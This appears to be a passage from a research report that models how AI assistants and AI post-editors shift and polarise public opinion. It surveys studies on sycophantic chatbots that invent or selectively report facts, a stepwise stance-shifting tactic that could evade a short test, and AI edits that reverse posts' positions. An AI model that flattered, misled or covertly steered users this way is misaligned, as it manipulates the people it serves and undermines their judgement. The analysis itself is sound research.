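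The comparison should also account for time. The Dallas participants spent a whole weekend on five policy areas, while a user may spend five minutes with an assistant. A fair test would either match the hours or report the effect of each influence for the amount of time people actually spend on it.

To predict how an assistant will affect a real population, the baseline should be a mix of what its users would have done instead, weighted by the time they would have spent on each activity. For example, they might have divided their time between like-minded talk and social media. If the effects of the two combine in proportion to the time spent on each, Assistant B leaves the camps closer together than the alternative when like-minded talk would have taken up more than 40% of that time, and further apart when it would have taken up less.

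## Modelling many private dialogues with one assistant

The Friedkin–Johnsen rule, in which people stay anchored to their starting opinions, also works for someone whose only outside influence is an assistant, because the assistant's stance can replace the neighbours' average opinion. Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* treats this rule, DeGroot averaging and bounded confidence within one framework, which makes it easy to swap one for another later. The formula below was derived from the Friedkin–Johnsen rule for this report. It is unpublished, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

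### The response function

An assistant's answer about the street closure may lean for or against it, and the lean may depend on what the user seems to think. The response function f gives the stance that the assistant conveys to a user whose current opinion is x. The simplest version is a straight line:

f(x) = ν + m(x − ν)

The neutral point ν is the opinion the assistant leaves unchanged, because a user at ν gets ν back. It need not be the middle of the scale or a fair position. The response slope m measures how far the assistant's stance follows the user's. Suppose ν is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a user stands at 20. With m = 0, the assistant conveys 60 to every user. With m = 0.5 it conveys 40 to this user, with m = 1 it mirrors the user's 20, and with m = 1.5 it exaggerates the user's opinion to 0. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or argue for what the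 user already thinks, raises m.

With the assistant as the only outside influence, the Friedkin–Johnsen rule becomes

x(t+1) = λx₀ + (1 − λ)f(x(t))

where x₀ is the user's opinion before the conversation and t counts the exchanges. The user settles at the point x* where another exchange would change nothing:

x* = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)m]

Subtracting ν from both sides gives a simpler form:

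x* − ν = k(x₀ − ν), where k = λ / [1 − (1 − λ)m]

Every user ends up k times as far from the neutral point as they began. The distance between any two users changes by the same factor, as does the standard deviation, and the mean moves from μ to ν + k(μ − ν). Disagreement narrows if m is below 1, because k is then also below 1, and widens if m is above 1. The formula holds only if (1 − λ)m is less than 1, which means m must be below 2 when λ = 0.5. Otherwise, users keep moving outwards until they reach the end of the scale.

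### Five residents, with an assistant and with each other

Suppose five residents rate the closure 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100, with λ = 0.5 and ν = 60. The last row of the table shows the same five people in a fully mixed discussion, where each weights everyone's current opinion equally, including their own.

| Arrangement | Final opinions | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any contact | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 28.3 |
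| Assistant, m = 0 | 35, 45, 55, 65, 75 | 55 | 14.1 |
| Assistant, m = 0.5 | 27, 40, 53, 67, 80 | 53 | 18.9 |
| Assistant, m = 1 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 28.3 |
| Assistant, m = 1.5, capped | 0, 0, 40, 80, 100 | 44 | 40.8 |
| Peer discussion | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 14.1 |

At m = 1.5, k is 2, so the residents would move to −40, 0, 40, 80 and 120. The first and last of these positions are off the scale, so those two residents stop at its ends. If the assistant's stance must also stay on the scale, the residents settle at 5, 15, 40, 80 and 95 instead. In both cases the resident who started at 50, with no view either way, becomes an opponent, because 50 is below this assistant's neutral point.

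An assistant that conveys the same stance to everyone reduces the spread exactly as much as peer discussion does. In both cases, everyone is pulled equally strongly towards a single point, and the location of that point does not affect how close together they end up. The reductions are equal at other values of λ, not only at 0.5. They also remain equal if people give half of their unanchored weight to their own current view, in which case both groups settle at two thirds of their original spread.

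The average opinion, however, differs between the two arrangements. Peer discussion leaves it at 50, where it started, while the assistant moves it to 55, halfway from 50 to 60. An analyst who knows only the spread cannot tell which arrangement produced it, and even the complete set of final opinions may not be enough. In a second town where residents start at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, the same assistant with m = 0 leaves them at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, exactly where peer discussion left the first town.

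One assistant can bring the opinions of different groups closer together even if the groups never meet. Suppose two cities average 30 and 70, each with a standard deviation of 15, and people talk only within their own city. Fully mixed discussion halves the spread inside each city but leaves the averages 40 points apart, so the overall standard deviation falls only from 25 to 21.4. If everyone consults the assistant with m = 0 instead, the averages move to 45 and 65, and the overall standard deviation drops to 12.5.

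An assistant with a slope between 0 and 1 narrows the spread of opinion less than fully mixed discussion does. To narrow it more than discussion, the assistant would need a negative slope, meaning it would lean against each user's view. At m = −0.5, for example, the five residents' opinions would keep only 40% of their original spread.

Measured slopes suggest which rows of the table are realistic. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, varied how strongly users seemed to believe a factual claim and estimated how much the assistant's expressed belief shifted in response. In conversation, the slopes of the leading models ranged from about 0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 0.28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the slopes ranged from 0.17 to 0.70. With λ = 0.5, the conversational slopes would leave 50% to 58% of the original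 spread, and the task slopes would leave 55% to 77%. These slopes are for factual claims and are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, so they may not apply to opinions on a street closure.

All of them are still well below 1. A sycophantic assistant can bring its users' opinions closer together as long as it shifts only part of the way towards each user's opinion. This may be why *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which tested a measurably sycophantic assistant, found no significant widening of the gap between people with opposite initial leanings.

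### What users do not learn from one another

If someone who rates the closure at 40 replaces the resident at 90, the average at the table falls by 10 points, and the other four settle 5 points lower than they otherwise would. The same substitution among the assistant's users does not affect the other four. This independence makes private dialogues easier to study than group discussions because each user counts as a separate observation, although a thousand users of one assistant are still a sample of only one assistant.

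It also means that what one user knows does not reach the others. A shopkeeper may know that all her deliveries arrive before seven in the morning, when a closure would hardly matter. At the table, she can tell everyone, but if she mentions it to the assistant, her neighbours won't hear of it in their own conversations. The assistant may well know more general arguments about car-free streets than all five residents together. Private dialogues can therefore expose each person to more arguments without spreading local knowledge among them.

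Users also do not see where the others stand, so they may not notice that they have moved closer together. But without a group to compare themselves with, they are not subject to social comparison, one of Sunstein's two causes of group polarization. The other cause, an unbalanced pool of arguments, can still operate if the assistant mostly offers arguments for one side.

Users don't change the assistant's ν or m, which matters most when they have no anchoring (λ = 0). In that case, if 0 ≤ m < 1, every user eventually converges to ν, wherever they started. A higher slope m only slows convergence. At m = 0.9, about 35% of the original distance from ν remains after ten exchanges.

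As with repeated peer discussions, the effect on anchored users builds up if each conversation starts from the opinion they held after the previous one. Each conversation then multiplies their distance from ν by k. At m = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, four conversations would reduce that distance to a fifth of its initial value.

### How agreement can push people outwards

An assistant can produce a slope above 1 without exaggerating what users think. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows that agreement can be enough if users treat it as evidence.

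In the model, a user is unsure which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round she states one of the claims, choosing it with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim. When it answers impartially, it reports one of them at random. When it answers sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the claim she has just made, and invents it if necessary. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the answer was impartial.

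Under these settings, each answer multiplies her odds by 1.5 in the direction it points. If she starts undecided, she becomes 99% sure once one side has had twelve more answers than the other. Suppose the chatbot is always sycophantic and she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous. She will say so 60% of the time and say the opposite 40% of the time, and each answer will push her towards the view she has just stated. On average, one round moves her log-odds about 20% further from zero, so near the middle of the scale the exchange behaves like one with a response slope of about 1.2 and a neutral point at even odds.

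Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven rates of sycophancy, with every user undecided at the start. Users very rarely became at least 99% sure of the false claim when the chatbot was impartial. This was significantly more common when 10% of the chatbot's answers were sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when every answer was. Other users became equally sure of the truth, so users who started with the same view ended up divided between opposing beliefs.

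A ban on false statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because a chatbot with two facts can choose which one to present. If vaccines are safe, each fact has a 40% chance of suggesting danger, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two does. A chatbot that always picks the true fact that best supports what the user says can therefore support the false claim in 64% of the rounds in which she makes it, and the true claim in 84% of the rounds in which she makes it. On average, its answers move her towards the truth if she is less than about 71% sure of the false claim, and further from the truth if she is more sure. An impartial chatbot has no such threshold, since 60% of its answers favour the truth whatever she says.

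Warning users also helped only partly. In another version of the model, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was as she talked to it. She was misled less often, and very high rates of sycophancy became less dangerous because she could detect them. But rates between 10% and 50% still increased the number of users who became sure of the false claim. A chatbot restricted to true facts misled these users more than one that made facts up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

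*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers an assistant that produces examples as if the user's hypothesis were true. Users who take the examples as independent evidence change their beliefs, even though this assistant seems to match the m = 1 case, where the linear model predicts no change. Suppose many users are 60% sure of a claim, and each example has the same evidential strength as in Chandra and colleagues' model. After one round, 52% of them are 69% sure and the other 48% are 50% sure. The average is still 60%, as Batista and Griffiths prove it must be for ideal Bayesian users. Over further rounds, individuals become more certain while the population as a whole learns nothing, so an experiment that reports only the average belief would find no effect.

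An experiment with 557 people tested whether they would mistake a chatbot's agreement for evidence. Participants had three rounds with a chatbot to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. Of those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with 5.9% of those who had the default chatbot and 8.4% of those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. The default chatbot also inflated participants' confidence about as much as the one instructed to confirm guesses. The result shows that people can mistake agreement for evidence, although a five-minute number puzzle is very different from a political argument.

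The straight-line response function cannot show how a population with one peak of opinion splits into two camps, because it stretches or shrinks the whole distribution without changing its shape, at least until people reach the ends of the scale. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) uses a curved rule for a user's log-odds. The total feedback gain in this model is the strength of the assistant's echo multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. Below a critical gain, the user's scepticism outweighs the feedback and they return to a moderate view. Above it, the moderate view becomes unstable and the user moves to one of two extreme states. At twice the critical gain in the symmetric version, those states correspond to about 90% confidence in one claim or the other. Two users who start just either side of even odds can therefore end up far apart, whereas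 a straight-line rule would keep them close together for a long time.

No experiment has established where this critical gain lies for real people. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) notes that earlier models of such spirals also include only the user and the chatbot, with no friends or family to contradict it.

### Users who ignore a distant stance

In the linear model, people listen to the assistant however far its stance is from their own. If each resident instead ignores any stance more than 25 points away, an assistant that gives everyone a stance of 60 influences only the residents at 50 and 70. The five residents end up at 10, 30, 55, 65 and 90, with a standard deviation of 27.7 instead of the 14.1 in the linear model.

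Researchers have studied fixed sources of this kind for years, usually in populations whose members also talk to each other. Hegselmann and Krause (2015), in *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders*, added a constant signal to the bounded confidence model and found that a more intense signal may have less effect. In a small example, two people start at 50 and 70, a constant signal stays at 90, and at each step both people average their own opinion with all others within 25 points of it. If the signal counts as one person, the person at 70 moves slowly enough to draw the other up, and both end at 90. If the signal counts as twenty people, the person at 70 jumps to about 87 in one step. The other has reached only 60, which is more than 25 points from both the first person and the signal, and stays there.

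Hegselmann (2014) found the same pattern in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, which simulated 50 ordinary people and between 1 and 50 radicals. For some confidence bounds, a few radicals converted nobody, a larger group converted everyone, and a still larger group converted fewer people. He ran each combination only once, from evenly spaced starting opinions, so populations with unevenly spaced opinions might behave differently.

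A related result comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's model of culture. Each person has a list of features, such as religion or favourite sport, and one of several possible traits for each feature. The more traits two people share, the more likely they are to interact, and when they do, one copies a trait from the other. People with no traits in common never interact. In *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci added a fixed media message to a population of 2,500, with ten features and 35 possible traits for each. Without the message, the population settled on a single culture. With a weak message, everyone adopted the media's culture, but when people turned to the media in more than about 5% of their interactions, the population broke up into many cultures.

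Peres and Fontanari (2011), in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*, attribute this to the fact that someone who shares no trait with the message cannot respond to it. If there are F features with q equally common traits each, a fraction (1 − 1/q)^F of the population starts in that position. This is a third of the population with five features and five traits per feature, and three quarters with the numbers that González-Avella and colleagues used. These people can pick up one of the message's traits from their neighbours, but the more time everyone spends on the media, the less contact neighbours have. On this account, diversity persisted because the strong message displaced the conversations that would have reduced it.

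Peres and Fontanari's simulations show the most fragmentation when people interact only with the media. That case has the same structure as private dialogues with an assistant that conveys one fixed message. According to *Local versus global interactions in nonequilibrium transitions*, a message that follows the majority would not eliminate the fragmentation either, because it does not influence people who have nothing in common with it.

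These models probably overestimate how often people would ignore an assistant, because someone who asks it a question has already chosen to listen, unlike someone who passes a newspaper stand. They may still dismiss an answer too far from their own view, and the models describe what would happen to the population if many people did.

### An assistant that adapts to each user

An assistant can avoid these limits by adapting something other than its stance. *Setting the Agenda* (Pinto, Balenzuela and Dorso, 2015) models a newspaper with ten sections, one of which always promotes the same position while the others can change to suit readers. With 60 possible traits per feature, a newspaper that never changed won over slightly less than a quarter of the population. One that matched its other sections to the interests of people it had not yet convinced won over everyone.

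That newspaper took about as long to convince the last quarter of the population as the first three quarters, because the remaining readers had little in common and a single edition could not suit them all. An assistant can write for a cyclist in one conversation and a shopkeeper in another while conveying 60 to both. If this makes all five residents listen, they end up at 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75, as in the simple case with m = 0. Adapting examples and tone to each resident therefore strengthens the pull towards the neutral point.

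Adapting the stance itself lets the assistant reach more users but weakens its pull on each. The distance between a user's opinion and the assistant's stance is (1 − m)|x − ν| for slopes up to 1. If users ignore anything more than ε away, the assistant reaches everyone within ε/(1 − m) of its neutral point. With ε = 25 and m = 0, it reaches only the residents between 35 and 85. With m = 0.5, it just reaches the resident at 10, and all five move to the positions shown for that slope in the table. Their standard deviation falls to 18.9, compared with 27.7 when the assistant conveys 60 to everybody. Some mirroring can therefore narrow disagreement more than none if users would otherwise ignore the assistant. Once the assistant reaches the furthest user, more mirroring only weakens its pull.

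The assistant can also adapt during the conversation. *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) studies a campaigner who tries to bring voters into a target range under bounded confidence and may state a different opinion in each round. In the test case, eleven voters start evenly spread over the whole scale, three of them in the target range. A campaign can have at most six voters in the range after six rounds, but all eleven after ten. The campaigner must state the same opinion to every voter in a given round, whereas an assistant could choose a separate sequence of opinions for each user.

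For the resident at 10, the assistant could begin at 35, the furthest stance this person will accept, and then stay 25 points ahead as the resident moves, until the assistant's stance reaches 60. The resident would settle at 35, the full effect of an assistant with m = 0, but a direct answer of 60 would have had no effect. This works only while the user trusts the assistant, and a user who notices the shifting stance may well discount it.

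Simulations of such cases should use exact fractions, because rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic can put an opinion that lies exactly at the bound on the wrong side of it. Hegselmann and colleagues found a campaign that appeared to convince ten voters, but when they recalculated it exactly, it convinced only four.

A test of the assistant could also easily miss the gradual approach. The assistant's first answer to the resident at 10 is 35, halfway between the resident and the neutral point, so a test that stopped there would record a slope of 0.5 for this user. Over the rest of the conversation, the assistant's stance would move to 60.

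## When the assistant's users also talk to each other

An assistant's users go on talking to friends, relatives and colleagues, many of whom have put the same question to the same assistant. To add these conversations to the model, split the outside influence on each person into two parts. A share β, the person's reliance, comes from the assistant, and the rest comes from other people:

xᵢ(t+1) = λxᵢ(0) + (1 − λ)[βν + (1 − β) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)]

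For now, the assistant conveys the same stance ν to everyone. In a fully mixed population, the average opinion settles at a mixture of ν and the average starting opinion. The weight of ν in that mixture is

(1 − λ)β / [λ + (1 − λ)β]

Suppose β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. The assistant's stance, ν, has a direct weight of 5% in each update, so the first update moves everyone 5% of the way to ν. People also give 45% of their weight to others' current opinions, so the second update adds 2.25 percentage points, the third adds about 1, and the total approaches 9%. At λ = 0.1, the direct weight is 9% and the weight on others' opinions is 81%, so the total approaches 47%.

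The last column of the table shows the five residents from the previous section, who average 50, with an assistant that conveys 60.

| Anchoring (λ), with β = 0.1 | Direct pull | Final weight of ν | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 9% | 50.9 |
| 0.3 | 7% | 19% | 51.9 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 47% | 54.7 |
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 60 |

Without anchoring, nothing pulls people back towards their starting opinions, so any constant source eventually determines the average. Fully mixed discussion leaves the average unchanged, while the assistant closes a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. After 22 steps, about a tenth of the original distance remains. At β = 0.01 the average ends at the same place but takes about 229 steps to get that close, and the town's debate about the street may be over by then.

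At λ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the residents' final opinions is 14.1 for every value of β, because a fixed stance and fully mixed discussion narrow opinion equally.

Discussion also dampens the effect of an assistant that exaggerates. With a response slope of 1.5, isolated residents' opinions ended up with a standard deviation of 40.8. When the same assistant supplies only a tenth of the outside influence, the standard deviation is 15.3. Mirroring also weakens the assistant's pull on the average opinion. An assistant with slope m has the same effect on the average as one with a fixed stance and a reliance of β(1 − m).

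### Sources that never change their opinion

The assistant has this much influence because its users don't influence it in return. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) compares a media source that never updates its opinion with one that updates like everyone else. If influence between any two parties is equally strong in both directions, as the paper assumes, a source that updates can raise the sum of people's opinions by at most the value of its own. Among 1,000 people with opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, it could therefore raise the average by at most 0.1 points. An assistant is closer to the fixed source, unless its developer retrains it on what users say.

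Strong anchoring protects a population only if the anchors stay fixed. If they reset to people's latest opinions after each round of discussion, then at λ = 0.5 each round closes 9% of the remaining distance to ν, and about a tenth of the original distance is left after 24 rounds.

Out and colleagues proved a related result for two opposed and equally strong sources, in networks where everyone has the same number of contacts. If anchors reset in this way, people's final opinions depend on the sources and the network, and no longer on their initial opinions. Suppose half of a fully mixed town uses an assistant that conveys 40 and the other half uses one that conveys 80. With β = 0.1, the two groups end up at 58 and 62. If people talked only within their own group, the groups would end up at 40 and 80.

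### Like-minded and mixed company

Suppose again that two cities average 30 and 70, and people talk only within their own city. If a tenth of the outside influence on each person comes from an assistant that conveys 60, and λ = 0.1, the averages move to 44 and 65, and the gap falls from 40 to 21. Fully mixed discussion between the cities would reduce the gap to 4 without any assistant.

The city at 30 moves 14 points here, while a mixed town that averages 50 would move less than 5. An assistant near the middle of the scale should therefore shift one-sided groups more than mixed ones. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) reports this pattern in 50,000 simulated discussions of 50 controversial statements. On a five-point scale, an assistant told to be neutral changed the average rating by 0.12 points in groups of four similar people and by 0.07 in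 mixed groups of seven. However, language models played all the participants. The measure also counts differences in either direction, so chance variation inflates both figures.

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed human and AI participants on a five-by-five grid, where they chose and revised statements on a polarizing topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarized than all-human or all-AI networks. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the AI participants were neighbours in the network rather than private advisers.

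### People who never open the assistant

In the 1940s and 1950s, the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz argued that mass media often influence the public in two steps. The media first reach opinion leaders, who follow the news closely, and these people then influence others in conversation. Anyone can consult an assistant directly, so influence no longer has to pass through a few attentive people. Their conversations still matter for people who don't use an assistant.

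Suppose half of a fully mixed town uses the assistant, with β = 0.1 for users and λ = 0.1 for everyone. Users end up 34% of the way to ν, and non-users 28%. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a gap of only 6 percentage points and could easily conclude that the assistant has little effect, although it has moved the town's average opinion 31% of the way to ν. The non-users are a poor control group because the assistant has also influenced them through their neighbours.

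Opinion leaders can make the effect larger. If only a tenth of the town uses the assistant but those people take half of their outside influence from it, the average again moves 31% of the way. If that tenth also receives half of everyone's attention in conversation, the average moves 64% of the way.

### AI that edits what people say to each other

AI can also affect the second step by changing the messages people send one another. LinkedIn, for example, offered to improve users' posts for more than two years before it discontinued the feature. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models from five families on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models either drafted a post from a one-sentence argument or improved an existing tweet, with instructions to keep the writer's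 voice and meaning.

The researchers used five embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each model's score depended on whether the text was more similar to the average human text labelled "in favour" or to the average one labelled "against". The final score averaged the five, with more weight on the more accurate models. It put about 87% of the human tweets and 90% of the arguments on the correct side.

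The bias of an edit is the score after editing minus the score before. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, had a significant bias on all six topics in the tweet collection. It shifted posts in favour of feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. The bias towards both Clinton and Trump suggests that the model partly makes posts more positive about whatever they mention. That can't be the whole explanation, because 22% of the arguments for the death penalty became arguments against it after editing, while hardly any changed in the opposite direction.

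The main analysis left out posts that changed sides when edited, since a writer would be unlikely to publish them, but such reversals were common. Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour, and fewer than 1% the other way. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were 19% and about 1%. Some reversals seem to have happened because the model missed sarcasm. One post mocked alarm about melting ice and had a climate-hoax tag, but the edited version was an earnest call for climate action.

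The opinion a model gives when asked directly only roughly predicts how it edits posts. The correlation between the two was 0.41, and the models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but tended to make posts less favourable to it. Models from different families mostly leaned the same way, so a platform could not rely on their biases to cancel out.

To work out the effect on a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues changed the Friedkin–Johnsen rule so that people respond to their neighbours' opinions as edited by the AI. If the edit follows a straight line with slope m and neutral point ν, the rule becomes

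xᵢ(t+1) = λxᵢ(0) + (1 − λ)[(1 − m)ν + m Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)]

This equation is the same as the one for a private assistant with a fixed stance, except that 1 − m replaces β. The researchers describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. An editor that moves every message a tenth of the way towards ν therefore has the same effect as an adviser that supplies a tenth of everyone's outside influence.

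They proved that opinions under this rule settle at a single equilibrium. When everyone is equally anchored and has the same total influence on others, the average shifts by

(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

times the bias that one round of editing would add to people's starting opinions. At m = 0.9, this factor is 4.7 for λ = 0.1 but only 0.91 for λ = 0.5. The second figure may seem to contradict the growth from 5% to 9% calculated earlier. The final shift is the same 9% in both cases, but Tsirtsis and colleagues compare it with the full 10% change in the text, whereas the direct pull counts only the half of that change that gets past people's anchoring.

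Later simulations used real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus, and replaced the straight line with curves fitted to Gemma's edits. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users and 1.8 million connections. As more users let the AI edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion moved further towards the AI's bias. With 60% of users doing so, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the minority. In the fully mixed linear model, a factor of 8.9 would require λ to be about 0.1 or lower, so the figure applies to people who are easily influenced.

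### How editing differs from private advice

A private AI adviser can influence someone who never discusses the topic with anyone else. In the model, an AI that edits people's messages has no effect on such a person, but it reaches people who have never used AI, through messages from those who have. Readers assume the edited opinion is their friend's own, so they have no reason to discount it as coming from a machine. Someone with an opinion of 10 who would ignore an assistant's stance of 60 may well listen to a neighbour at 30 whose message the AI has moved to 33.

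Writers seldom correct the text before they send it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs about political proposals and then to edit AI versions until these reflected their opinions. Writers changed the AI text only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. Separate readers, not told which version they were reading, rated writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100, when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In a follow-up experiment, warning writers about such distortions did not reliably change how often they edited the AI text or preferred it.

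An editor that makes everyone sound more extreme behaves like one with a slope above 1, whereas the "invisible neighbor" result assumes a slope below 1. The two kinds of distortion can occur together. Posts for and against the street closure might both become more forceful while their average moves towards one side. Neighbours would then think they disagree more than they do.

AI can also change how people understand a message after its author has posted it. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined the "Explain this post" feature on X, which uses the Grok model to add context. They ran Grok with X's published instructions five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, and a second language model classified the resulting 1,170 claims. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's position and 10% opposed it, while most claims about pro-life posts were supportive and 4%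 were opposed. The estimated gap in support between the two groups of posts was 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

The researchers traced the gap to one of the four guidelines in Grok's instructions, an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. When they removed it, neither the gap in support nor the smaller one in opposition was statistically significant. A platform can therefore change the bias by editing a single sentence in the instructions, without retraining the model. The researchers audited only one topic, using posts from 2016, and did not test whether Grok's explanations changed readers' opinions.

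### A chatbot first, then a person

A private dialogue with an assistant may also affect how someone behaves in their next conversation with a person. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, asked 83 people whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each participant first discussed the question with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that gave arguments on both sides, consistently opposed the participant, or consistently agreed. Each then discussed it by text with a human partner. The partner was actually a member of the research team, who disagreed from a script and gradually worked towards consensus.

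After the chatbot conversation, 59% of those with the opposing chatbot had changed their stated position, compared with 31% for the balanced one and 33% for the reinforcing one. Becoming unsure also counted as a change. Only the difference between opposing and balanced was statistically significant. The researchers did not measure opinions again after the human discussion, so the experiment cannot show whether talking to a person strengthened or reversed the chatbot's effect.

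Participants did talk differently depending on which chatbot they had used. They expressed agreement with their human partner in 49% of the exchanges after a reinforcing chatbot, 39% after a balanced one and 31% after an opposing one. If agreeable chatbots make people more willing to accept what others say, they could strengthen peer influence, which the model would represent as weaker anchoring. But the participants may only have been more polite. The statistical test also overstates how certain the difference is, because it treated 502 exchanges from 83 people as independent.

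### Informed people in a misled population

*Teacher Knows It Best* adds social contacts to the curved rule from *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, under which a sycophantic chatbot can leave a user with a stable false belief. Users' beliefs also move towards those of their contacts, with some random variation. A small group of "teachers" holds some of the best-connected positions in the network. They may start out misled too, but they learn the truth and pass it on without being influenced by anyone.

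In simulations of 1,000 people without teachers, the population remained in the false state. With teachers, the average belief changed slowly until the false state became unstable, and then the population moved out of it. In the linear model, by contrast, if an assistant at 60 and informed people at 20 had equal influence, they would bring an unanchored population to 40.

The model also includes a limited budget, defined as the teachers' share of connections multiplied by the speed at which they change their beliefs. For the same budget, a few very well-connected teachers who learn quickly work better than many who learn slowly, as long as the teachers start out more misled than the population is at its tipping point.

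Much of this follows from the assumptions. The teachers' log-odds move towards the truth at a constant rate without limit, so their pull eventually overcomes any fixed resistance. The equations can therefore estimate when the population will tip, but they can't test whether it would, and no one has tested the model on people. The formula for the timing also assumes that people conform strongly to their contacts, and it fitted the simulations poorly when conformity was weak or when people's contacts tended to know each other. In real networks, contacts often do know each other. The average clustering coefficient, which measures how often a user's contacts are connected to each other, was 0.57 in the Twitter data that Tsirtsis and colleagues used.

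## When the assistant learns from the opinions it has influenced

In the models so far, the assistant's neutral point stays fixed, however far the assistant moves public opinion. In practice, developers keep training new assistants on what people write, including reviews, comments and reports that people post after consulting an assistant. They also train on users' ratings of answers and sometimes on the conversations themselves. The new assistant's answers can then reflect opinions that the old one helped to form.

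A shorter feedback loop occurs within a single conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a chatbot's stance moved substantially closer to the user's over several turns, without retraining.

### An assistant that follows the population

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study the longer loop by adding an AI "aggregator" to DeGroot averaging. Each person starts with an independent, unbiased estimate of some unknown quantity, and no new information arrives later. After the first round, the aggregator's output a and each person's belief p change as follows:

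a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ αᵢpᵢ(t)

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼpⱼ(t) + βᵢa(t)

The training weight αᵢ is person i's share of the training data, so it is high for people who post a lot. Reliance βᵢ means the same as before, but can differ between people. The refresh parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its old output that the aggregator keeps at each step, so a low ρ means fast retraining.

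Under these rules everyone ends up with the same belief. The learning gap is the distance between that consensus and the simple average of the original estimates, which is the best answer anyone could get by pooling them. The aggregator improves learning if it leaves a smaller gap than discussion alone.

In a fully mixed town where everyone has the same reliance, the consensus is

[(1 − ρ)s̄ + βA] / (1 − ρ + β)

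where s̄ is the average of the original estimates and A is their average weighted by the training weights. This formula is this report's own, though it follows from the paper's rules. Suppose residents estimate how many cars an hour use the shopping street. Their estimates average 500, but the people who write most online guess high, so A is 560. With β = 0.1, A has a weight of 0.5 at ρ = 0.9, and the town settles on 530. At ρ = 0.5, A's weight is about 0.17 and the town settles on 510.

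Fast retraining does less damage here because residents have already reached the right average through discussion, and the assistant soon copies it. An assistant that is retrained slowly keeps repeating its first, skewed sample. Discussion alone would have ended at 500, so in this town the assistant either does harm or, if its training data are representative, makes no difference.

The people in this model have no anchoring, so a bias in the first sample can last forever. Tsirtsis and colleagues mention an extension of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule that includes both anchoring and retraining. If residents of the fully mixed town keep a weight λ on their first estimates, a similar calculation gives a final average of s̄ + (1 − λ)β(A − s̄), whatever the speed of retraining. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the average moves 9% of the way to A. It would move 47% of the way if the assistant's stance never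 changed. Retraining weakens the assistant's influence in this case because its stance drifts back towards the public's.

### Two districts and the speed of retraining

The main result of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper is about a population divided into two "islands", a majority and a minority, whose members listen mostly to their own side. Suppose two thirds of the town live in the north and estimate 600 cars on average, while the third who live in the south estimate 300. The best estimate is again 500. If two people from the same district are ten times as likely to be connected as two people from different districts, discussion alone leads the town to settle on 533. Southerners listen to the north more than northerners listen to the south, so the northern estimates count for too much.

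If we add an assistant whose training data represent the districts in proportion to their size, its effect depends on who uses it. The table applies the paper's formula to two cases, one in which southerners have a reliance of 0.99 and northerners 0.01, and one with the figures reversed. The last two columns show the share of the training weight the north would need for the assistant to improve on discussion alone.

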